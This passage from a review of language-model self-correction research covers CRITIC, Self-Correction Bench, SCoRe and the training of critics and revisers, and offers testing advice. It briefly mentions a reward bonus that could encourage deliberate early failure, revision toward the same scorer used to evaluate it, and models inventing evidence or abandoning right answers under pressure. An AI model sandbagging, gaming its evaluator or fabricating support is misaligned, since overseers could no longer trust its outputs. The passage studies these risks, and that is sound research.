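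Such experiments can still show that a whole procedure produces good final answers, but to show that revision itself helps, they must give the first attempt the same instructions as the revision and, where possible, the same resources. Kamoi and colleagues also found that many studies never compared revision with other uses of the same computing power, such as voting.

### Letting tools supply the missing information

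*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) tested what tools add to self-correction. For factual questions, the model answered, wrote a search query, read a short extract from the top result, used it to criticize the answer, and revised, for up to three rounds. For mathematics, it wrote a program and received the output or error message. A control condition kept the procedure but removed the tool, so the model had to produce the evidence itself. The table shows results for the ChatGPT of early 2023.

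| Task | First answer | Revised without the tool | Revised with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, AmbigNQ | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% |
| Factual questions, TriviaQA | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.1% |
| Factual questions, HotpotQA | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% |
| Programs for GSM8K | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| Programs for questions about tables | 75.0% | 87.0% | 89.0% |

Search clearly helped on AmbigNQ and HotpotQA, and not only because the model had first answered without it. When the model could search before answering, a later round of checking still raised accuracy from 52.0% to 60.4% on AmbigNQ and from 63.7% to 75.5% on TriviaQA, though accuracy on HotpotQA fell slightly.

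The mathematical results are much weaker evidence for the value of tools. Most of the improvement appeared without the interpreter, especially on questions about tables. The correction prompt may have contained guidance that the first prompt lacked, as in the Self-Refine task, but the experiment doesn't settle this. An older model, text-davinci-003, got slightly worse on GSM8K without the interpreter and slightly better with it.

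Gou and colleagues also used Perspective, a program that scores text for insults and other abuse. ChatGPT wrote 25 continuations of each of 1,000 harmless prompts, and 19.2% of the prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. That share was 22.3% after ChatGPT revised on its own judgement and 4.0% after it revised using Perspective's scores. But Perspective also graded the final texts, so ChatGPT was revising to improve the same scores used to evaluate it.

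In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, models quickly fixed syntax errors and crashes after running their programs, but still had difficulty with logic errors.

### Errors that a model corrects only in someone else's text

A model may fail to correct itself because it lacks the knowledge to recognize the error, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing the same wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. The tests ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics.

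Tsui measures the difference as a blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own / accuracy when the error is the user's).

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 75%, which is the relative drop in accuracy. Across 14 openly available models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The models could often correct an error but did not when it appeared in their own replies.

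Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors unaided and 79.3% with "Wait". Tsui attributes the effect to training data. In several common sets of training conversations, the typical example contained no words like "wait" or "hold on", whereas examples written by reasoning models usually contained many. So ordinary models had seen few examples of a writer stopping to correct a mistake.

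"Wait" is not yet a proven remedy, though. Every question in the test contained an error, so the results measure *f* but not *b*. A model that also reconsiders right answers may change some of them to wrong ones. Most of the errors were also not the model's own. When Tsui presented errors that models had really made as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Pasting a draft into a new conversation as if somebody else had written it may therefore help a little, but most of a model's real errors would probably remain.

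Besides authorship, the two conditions differ in whether the model is partway through a turn, continuing its own reply, or starting a new one to answer a user. Ordinary self-correction falls between them because the model wrote the draft but the request to check it comes in a new message.

### What reasoning training has changed

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's test. With reasoning mode on, the same Qwen model recovered from 89.4% of the errors. It made these corrections while still writing its response, so the result doesn't show that it can improve an answer it has already finished.

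#### Inside a chain of thought

Even within a single response, reasoning models correct their answers less often than their frequent reconsideration suggests. *First Try Matters* (2025) analyzes eight reasoning models working on mathematics, tracking every point at which a model states a possible answer and then keeps thinking. More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

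Those percentages partly reflect correct first answers, which leave nothing to fix. They also exclude mistakes the model corrects before it first states an answer. Much of the benefit of reasoning training may therefore come early in the chain.

Early mistakes seem especially hard to correct. *TuringSpace* (2026) examined failures by openly available reasoning models on interactive CAPTCHAs, puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. The models usually misread the screen in their first steps, and more than four fifths of the reasoning then built on the misreading. Some reached the correct solution along the way but returned to their first interpretation and made up evidence to support it. The analysis covers only failures, so it can't show how often the models recovered from a bad start.

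#### After the answer is finished

The most useful recent test of finished answers is *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), in which five models answered questions and then revised their answers with no outside information. The paper reports the share of all questions that went from wrong to right and the share that went from right to wrong. Dividing the first by the share of initial answers that were wrong gives *f*, and dividing the second by the share that were right gives *b*.

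| Model and task | Accuracy before | Wrong answers fixed (*f*) | Right answers spoiled (*b*) | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical formulas | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, logical formulas | 78.6% | 68% | 0.5% | 92.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning with options | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | 20.0% |
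| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 35.4% |

For the logical formulas, a model has to mark each statement true or false so that every condition holds. Finding such a combination is hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions. The models fixed most of their wrong answers and spoiled almost no correct ones, which contradicts any blanket claim that language models can't correct their own reasoning.

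On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose by 6.5 points because few of its first answers were right. By the break-even formula, the same revision behavior would lower its accuracy on any set of questions where more than about 22% of its first answers were right. Gemini's gain amounts to about two questions and could easily be chance.

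Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with fresh attempts, so part of the gain on the exam questions may come from answering again rather than from checking the draft. This is less of a concern for the logical formulas, because almost no right answers changed.

Two other models rated how easy it was to check answers in each part of a varied reasoning benchmark. Self-correction tended to help more where checking was easier, with a correlation of 0.65. When no answer is definitely right, a request to revise can lead a model to replace its answer rather than improve it. In a word-association game, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse.

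Stronger models may also gain less because their errors are harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of a stronger DeepSeek model's. GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors after three rounds, while DeepSeek stopped improving after one round, at 20%. If stronger models are generally left with mistakes in how they set up the problem, then *f* falls as the break-even requirement rises. This comparison covers too few models to establish that as a rule.

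Models also have trouble recognizing which of their answers are already right. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), most models judged their own answers correctly 60% to 80% of the time, yet self-correction changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A model that starts with 80 right answers out of 100 and judges both right and wrong answers with 70% accuracy would send 14 wrong answers for revision, but also 24 right ones.

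Reasoning seems to make models somewhat less likely to abandon right answers when someone asks them to reconsider. According to *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), Qwen3-32B abandoned right answers under pressure more often when its reasoning mode was off. Even with reasoning on, when its stated answer first changed, its written reasoning still supported the right answer about half the time. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also describes reasoning models that dropped correct answers after simple questioning with no new information, though GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 rarely did.

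None of these studies isolated the effect of reasoning training on how models revise finished answers. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports steady gains from refinement for DeepSeek-R1, but with diminishing returns. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) also includes reasoning models, but warns that its comparison doesn't show what their training caused. A proper test would give the same finished drafts to matched models with and without that training, then count how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Developers can also train self-correction directly, for example with the reinforcement-learning method SCoRe.

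### Choosing between self-correction, an outside critique and fresh attempts

The choice depends mainly on who or what can recognize a right answer. Take the first row of the table that fits.

| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| A program can check the answer | Sample fresh answers until one passes. If the model keeps failing, give it the results of the check and ask for a revision. |
| The answer depends on facts or preferences that the model lacks | Get a critique from a person or source that has them. |
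| The model can check the answer in small steps that are easier than the task | Ask for one round of self-correction and list the checks. |
| The answer is short, such as a number or an option | Sample several fresh answers and take the most common. |
| None of these | Keep the draft, unless a trial shows that revision helps. |

A model's answers can get worse after it reads a weaker model's solutions. Reitich had one model solve 500 arithmetic problems again after reading another's solutions. Mistral's solutions helped Llama 3.2 correct 32 wrong answers but led it to change 114 right answers to wrong ones. When Mistral read Llama 3.2's solutions, it corrected 263 wrong answers and changed ten right ones to wrong.

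Self-correction can outperform voting. In *CyberCorrect* (2026), Self-Refine reached 70.3% with fewer calls to the model than voting over five answers, which reached 67.5%. In the same paper, 22.7% of simple retries made the output worse. Better error detection, together with rules for stopping early and restoring an earlier version, reduced this to 8.2%. Asking for more than two revisions is rarely worthwhile, since accuracy generally levelled off after one or two rounds in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025).

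If you plan to use self-correction on many similar tasks, try it first on a sample with known answers:

1. Write the best first prompt you can, including every requirement you would mention when asking for a revision.
2. Have the model revise all its answers, including the right ones, without telling it which are which.
3. Count the answers it fixes and the answers it spoils. If it fixes 12 and spoils eight, test more, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time.
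4. Spend the same number of calls on fresh answers and a vote, and use self-correction only if it does better.
5. Repeat the trial when you change the model or the type of task. A better model starts with more right answers to spoil, so a revision prompt that used to help may begin to do harm.

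## Training models to act on critiques

To improve a model's revisions, developers can train the reviser, the critic or both. Training a reviser keeps the critique in the input and raises log P(*y′* | *x*, *y*, *c*), whereas imitation learning from language feedback drops the critique and raises log P(*y′* | *x*). *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that early studies left the critique out and later ones kept it so that models could learn which correction goes with which comment. The paper warns that models trained this way may also learn to follow critiques that are wrong.

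| What developers train | Data they need | What the training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A reviser, by imitation | Drafts and better versions of them, with or without critiques | Reproducing the better version |
| A reviser, by reinforcement | Tasks, and a critic that can comment on any output and score it | A high score after one or more revisions |
| A model that corrects itself | Tasks with known answers | A right answer at the second or a later attempt |
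| A critic | Some example critiques, then tasks with reference outputs | A good revision by somebody else |

People can write all the training texts, as they did for Chen and colleagues' program repairs, but this is slow. A stronger model can write them instead, as GPT-4 did for Wadhwa and colleagues' revisers. Most of the methods below avoid both approaches by using software to score outputs, damage correct ones, or describe the difference between a bad output and a good one.

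### Pairs of worse and better outputs

A model that writes ten programs for the same problem often gets some right and some wrong. Each wrong program can then serve as a draft and each right one as its revision, without anyone writing a correction. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, trained a corrector on such pairs:

1. A generator writes several outputs for each task, and a program scores them. For maths problems, the score is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise.
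2. Software pairs each output with every higher-scoring output for the same task.
3. The corrector learns to write the better output of a pair when given the worse one.
4. The corrector's own outputs join the collection, and the cycle repeats.

In the third step, the chance of using a pair is proportional to

exp(α × (*v*(*y′*) − *v*(*y*)) + β × *s*(*y*, *y′*)),

where *v* is the score, *s* is the similarity of the two texts, and α and β set the weight of each. The similarity term favours small repairs. Without it, a program with one wrong operation would as readily be paired with a completely different solution, which teaches the corrector to start again.

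The generators and correctors were small models, with about 1.3 billion parameters for the maths problems.

| Task | Generator alone | With the corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic problems, MultiArith | 60.0% right | 98.3% right |
| Four sets of arithmetic problems | 49.0% right | 73.5% right |
| School mathematics, GSM8K | 8.6% right | 21.3% right |
| Sentences that must contain given words | 91.4% of words included | 94.6% of words included |
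| Continuing harmless prompts | 52.0% of prompts led to toxic text | 2.6% of prompts led to toxic text |

The corrector also helped much larger generators. It raised an instruction-tuned GPT-3 from 36.8% to 45.0% on GSM8K, although it had trained only on a small model's drafts. In that test, it revised only incorrect programs, so it couldn't break a correct one, and it fixed about 13% of those it revised. A corrector that ignored the drafts but could solve 13% of those problems by itself would have scored the same, so the result doesn't show how much the corrector relied on the drafts.

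#### Adding written comments

Welleck and colleagues then gave the corrector a comment with each draft. For the word task, software compared the two texts in a training pair and described what the better one had added, as in "adding constraint word: read". This is an easy way to get critiques that the revision certainly follows. For the arithmetic problems, GPT-3 wrote the comments after seeing a correct solution, so its comments may have revealed some of the solutions.

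| Arithmetic problems, up to five corrections | Without comments | With comments |
|---|---|---|
| Revising every program | 74.3% | 81.8% |
| Revising only the wrong ones | 79.8% | 82.4% |

Comments added 7.5 points when the corrector revised every program, but only 2.5 when it revised just the incorrect ones. So about five of the 7.5 points came from leaving correct programs alone. The comment on a correct program was "Correct", which is useful information but doesn't test whether the corrector can carry out a request.

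### Structured comments on reasoning

In *REFINER*, Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2023) trained both a critic and a reviser. In their main example, the reviser turns a word problem into an equation, the critic comments on the equation ("The operator in #0 is incorrect"), and the reviser tries again.

The critic's training data came from correct equations with errors deliberately added. If software changes a plus sign to a minus sign, the type and position of the error are already known, so the software can fill them into a critique template. One correct equation can therefore produce many faulty drafts with accurate critiques.

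The reviser first learned, from a tenth of the training data, to write plausible equations. It then generated several attempts at each problem, received a comment on one chosen at random, and learned to produce the correct equation from the problem, the attempt and the comment. These comments came from a program that had access to the correct equation. The trained critic, which could make mistakes, supplied comments only during testing, so the reviser was trained on better comments than it later received.

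Paul and colleagues trained models on one collection of word problems and tested them on another, SVAMP. For comparison, they trained the same models by reinforcement learning, which gives a model only a numerical score.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning with a score | Trained and tested with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 34.1% | 31.5% | 47.2% |
| Larger | 46.7% | 48.2% | 53.8% |

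The gains over fine-tuned models of similar size were 3.2 points for deducing conclusions from artificial rules and 15 points for writing moral norms and actions to fit short stories.

The results in the last column reflect both training and the critic's comments, which only those models received during the test. The comments account for some of the benefit, since they raised GPT-3.5's share of correct equations from 64.1% to 67.3% without any further training. To measure what training adds, one has to compare the trained model with an untrained one that receives the same comments.

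### Practising in conversation

*Teaching Models to Improve on Tape* (Bezalel, Orgad and Globerson, 2025) introduces CORGI, a method that trains a model by reinforcement learning on whole conversations with an automatic critic. In one task, the model has to finish a sentence in exactly four words, the last of which is "first". The critic is a simple program that scores each attempt and reports if the ending is too long or has the wrong last word, so nobody has to write a correct answer. The model gets up to four attempts during training.

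The reward for a conversation is the best score of any attempt:

*r* = max(*s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ).

The reward depends on the best attempt. If the target is six words and the attempts have two, five and three, the reward comes from the attempt with five. This makes sense when the critic is also available after training, because software can return the best attempt. Rewarding the last attempt worked less well in a test on one task. But rewarding the best attempt doesn't penalize a model for ruining a good draft in the next round, so the model doesn't learn to leave good drafts alone. A user without an automatic scorer would have to notice that the earlier version was better.

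Bezalel and colleagues trained Llama models on five tasks at once and tested them on those tasks and on four new ones, such as forming a word from given letters and grouping pupils by whom they want to work with. They also trained a control model on the same tasks and scores, but gave it only one attempt at each task and no comments. In the test, every model received comments and had up to 10 attempts (Llama 2) or 20 (Llama 3).

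| Model and tasks | Untrained | Trained without comments | Trained with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, training tasks | 68.8% | 70.7% | 74.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, new tasks | 55.4% | 52.4% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, training tasks | 86.3% | 87.3% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, new tasks | 84.2% | 84.0% | 85.2% |

Training with comments beat training without them in every row of the table. The advantage grew over successive attempts, though the control model did as well or better on the first. The skill transferred to the new tasks, but the gain over the untrained model was only 3.1 points for Llama 2 and 1.0 for Llama 3. Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash with hints, and what it learned also transferred to new kinds of problem.

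The new tasks all had requirements that a program could check, so a model that learned to respond to "too long by two words" may not have learned to interpret critiques that a program can't check, such as "this paragraph drags".

Bezalel and colleagues also trained and tested Llama 2 on one task with every comment replaced by "Your output is incorrect. Please try again." This model did much worse than the one with detailed comments, so the content mattered. But it still beat an untrained model that received the same message. CORGI therefore partly teaches models to try something different after a failure, whatever the comment contains. This helps models that get stuck repeating a rejected draft, but it isn't faithful revision.

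### Teaching a model to correct itself

In self-correction, the model sees only the problem, its first answer and a standard request to fix any errors. An obvious way to train it is to fine-tune it on examples of successful corrections. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash and tested it on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. They used two kinds of example: real conversations in which the model had corrected itself, and artificial pairs of a wrong answer and a right one, much like Welleck's. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, and compared all these approaches with their own method, SCoRe.

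| Training examples | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Real corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Real corrections and unchanged right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Artificial pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Artificial pairs and pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
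| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all problems. Training on real corrections alone made the model change more right answers to wrong ones, probably because every first answer in its examples had been wrong. Adding examples with right first answers prevented this, but it also made the model fix fewer wrong answers. Adding them to the artificial pairs stopped the model from changing any answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

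#### Other people's mistakes

These failures occur partly because the errors in the examples differ from the errors the trained model makes. The examples come from the model before training, and training changes the errors it makes. Kumar and colleagues tracked one of the fine-tuned models and found that it became better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own.

The same thing happened with code. A model trained on artificial pairs repaired 59.8% of a set of faulty programs written by another model, and a model trained with SCoRe repaired 60.6%. But when each model revised its own programs, the share that worked fell from 56.1% to 54.3% for the first model and rose from 52.4% to 64.6% for the SCoRe model. A test using only ready-made drafts would have shown little difference between the two methods.

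Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive Introspection*, dealt with the mismatch by collecting fresh errors in each round of training. In their method, RISE, the current model makes several attempts at a problem. A better answer then follows each attempt, either from a stronger model or the best of 16 samples from the model itself. Fine-tuning gives more weight to answers with higher rewards, and the newly trained model supplies the errors for the next round.

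Qu and colleagues tested the models on GSM8K without telling them whether an answer was right. They compared the most common answer from five successive attempts with the most common answer from five independent ones.

| Model and source of better answers | First answer | Five successive attempts | Five fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, stronger model | 37.3% | 55.0% | 51.0% |
| Mistral 7B, stronger model | 35.3% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
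| Llama 3 8B, its own samples | 65.6% | 73.8% | 80.7% |
| Mistral 7B, its own samples | 36.8% | 39.5% | 44.4% |

Revision beat fresh attempts only for models that had learned from a stronger model. The self-taught Llama 3 gained 8.2 points over five attempts, compared with 7.2 before training. Training improved its first answers by 20 points, so it mostly taught the model to solve the problems rather than to revise its answers. Qu and colleagues had the computing power for only one round of self-taught training and expect more rounds to help.

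Transfer between datasets was uneven. A Llama 2 model trained on MATH improved from 19.3% to 32.6% over five attempts at GSM8K problems, but one trained on GSM8K improved only from 4.3% to 4.4% on MATH.

#### Why reinforcement learning can also teach copying

Training on fresh errors solves only part of the problem. A model rewarded whenever its second answer is right can learn to find and fix errors, or it can learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it. Both strategies can do equally well on the training problems, but repeating is easier to learn. Kumar and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts improved both answers but didn't widen the gap between them, and the model soon stopped changing its answer in most cases.

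SCoRe makes copying less profitable in two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. Training maximizes the average of

*r*(*y*₂) − β × *D*(new model's first answers, original model's first answers),

where *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *D* is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and β sets the strength of the penalty. Because the first answers stay as flawed as they were, the model can earn more only by revising them.

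In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus for progress:

bonus = α × (*r*(*y*₂) − *r*(*y*₁)).

With α = 2, for example, the second answer earns 3 if it corrects a wrong answer, 1 if it keeps a right one, 0 if it leaves a wrong one wrong, and −2 if it replaces a right one with a wrong one. A penalty, weaker this time, again limits how far the model drifts from a reference version.

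First answers were right 60.0% of the time both with and without the bonus, so there is no sign that the model learned to fail on purpose at first. The bonus could have encouraged this, because a wrong answer followed by a right one earns a total reward of 3, while two right answers earn only 2.

#### What SCoRe's gains consist of

After SCoRe training, revision raised the model's accuracy on MATH by 4.4 points, correcting 29 of the 500 answers and making seven correct ones wrong. The paper's headline figure of 15.6 points is the difference between this gain and the 11.2-point loss that revision caused before training. The model mainly learned when not to change an answer, since 14.4 of the 15.6 points came from making fewer correct answers wrong and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones.

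On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the pattern was the reverse. The model fixed 7.9% of the problems and spoiled 4.9% before SCoRe training, and fixed 15.2% and spoiled 3.0% afterward. It was trained on a different set of programming problems, so the improvement carried over to new ones.

Both stages seem to help. Removing the first stage cut the gain from revision on MATH from 4.4 points to 2.2, and removing the bonus cut it to 2.6, although each difference is only about ten answers out of 500. Reinforcement learning on single answers made first answers slightly more accurate (61.8%), but revision then lowered accuracy to 59.4%.

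Correction with SCoRe also improved accuracy more than fresh attempts did. With a budget of 32 answers per problem, taking the most common of 32 fresh answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 and correcting each once raised it by 10.5. However, SCoRe needs problems with known answers during training, and Kumar and colleagues trained models for only one round of correction.

### Training the critic

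A developer who uses somebody else's model often can't train it, but can still train a critic for it. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023), in *RL4F*, chose this approach because GPT-3 revised well from accurate human critiques, which suggested that better critiques were what it lacked. Their critic was less than one two-hundredth of GPT-3's size. They trained it in two stages:

1. The critic learns to imitate example critiques. For summaries, it had about 14,000 that people had written for Saunders and colleagues' project. For everyday plans it had only 253 training examples, with comments such as "You need to have music to play musical chairs." For sorting words alphabetically, software made 40,000 examples by damaging sorted lists.
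2. The critic comments on a draft, GPT-3 revises the draft, and the critic earns a reward for the result. For summaries and plans, the reward is the overlap in wording between GPT-3's revision and a reference text.

The second stage needs only tasks with reference outputs, which are much more common than human critiques. Akyürek and colleagues report that their critic improved scores on several measures of text similarity by up to 10% over other ways of producing critiques. These are relative gains, so a score of 50 would rise to at most 55.

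If a critic is rewarded only for how well GPT-3 revises, a false critique that happens to prompt a good revision receives the same reward as an accurate critique. A critic trained this way may also work less well with other revising models. Lan and colleagues reduced the second risk by judging each critique by the revisions of four different models.

Tayal and colleagues cite several other dedicated critics, including Shepherd (2023), whose comments were easier to act on than those of models without such training. Developers can also train both the critic and the editor on human work. For HelpSteer3 (2025), NVIDIA collected people's written feedback on answers to general requests and the edits that followed it, then trained one model to write feedback and another to edit.

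Some critics need no training. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) combines existing models into a system that splits an answer into single claims, searches for evidence on each, and passes the doubtful claims and their evidence to a reviser. The researchers also used the system to build a dataset of 17,522 answers, about 14,000 of them for training correctors. FactCorrector made the corrections in the dataset, so a model trained on them would probably learn its mistakes too.

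### How to tell what a reviser has learned

#### It may ignore the critique

Song and colleagues warned that a model may learn to ignore critiques, since it can earn higher rewards just by getting better at the task. A higher success rate after training therefore isn't enough to show that the model has learned to use critiques. Suppose a reviser succeeds 20% of the time without a critique and 30% with one. After training, it succeeds 45% and 55% of the time. Its success rate with critiques has risen by 25 points, but a critique still adds only ten, so the training hasn't made it better at using critiques.

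Removing the critique shows whether a model uses it when revising. Shuffling the critiques, as Chen and colleagues did, is a useful second test, though a shuffled critique can also mislead the reviser. Bezalel's experiment gave only the notice "incorrect", which separates the value of a critique's details from the value of knowing that something is wrong.

#### It may obey every critique

Most of the training data described above contains few or no wrong critiques. In REFINER, a program with the correct equation generated the comments, and Welleck's software described changes that had improved the text. A model that always complies does perfectly on such data, so the data doesn't teach it to check whether a critique is right.

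The test for a model trained to act on critiques is to give it sound drafts with deliberately wrong critiques and count how many drafts it makes worse. Drafts that need no correction are useful for testing even without a false critique. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues include 100 true claims, each with both supporting and conflicting evidence, and any change to the substance of these claims is an error.

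Developers could add wrong critiques to the training data, with the unchanged draft as the right response. This could teach the model not to revise at all, as happened in Kumar's experiments when right answers were added to the artificial pairs. The proportion of wrong critiques would also have to suit the critics whose feedback the model will receive.

#### It may copy the draft

Copying is easy to mistake for stability. The model that neither fixed nor spoiled an answer scored 55.0% on its second attempt, far above the untrained model's 41.4%. Counting corrected and spoiled answers separately reveals copying, as does measuring how much the text changes. Kumar and colleagues did both and found that the fine-tuned models often made no edits. The drafts should include some written by the trained model itself, since success with ready-made drafts may not carry over to its own.

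#### One draft, five tests

The school's letter about the museum trip shows how the tests relate to each other. Suppose the task includes a booking form that lists the £12 price and the refund policy, and the draft gives the right price but leaves out the policy.

| Critique | What a faithful reviser does | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: "Add the refund policy." | Adds it and keeps the rest | If the letter comes back unchanged, copying |
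| None, only a request to revise | May or may not add the policy | If it adds the policy just as often as with the critique, the critique made no difference |
| Bare notice: "Something is missing." | Compares the letter with the form | If it does as well as with the correct critique, the details made no difference |
| Shuffled: "Explain why the volcano erupted." | Leaves volcanoes out of the letter | If it adds a volcano, obedience |
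| Wrong: "The price should be £15." | Keeps £12 | If it writes £15, obedience |

Results from one letter are weak evidence, so a developer would run the five tests on a few hundred drafts, before and after training. Using only the test in the first row, the developer couldn't tell a model that had learned to act on critiques from one that had learned to add a refund policy to every school letter.
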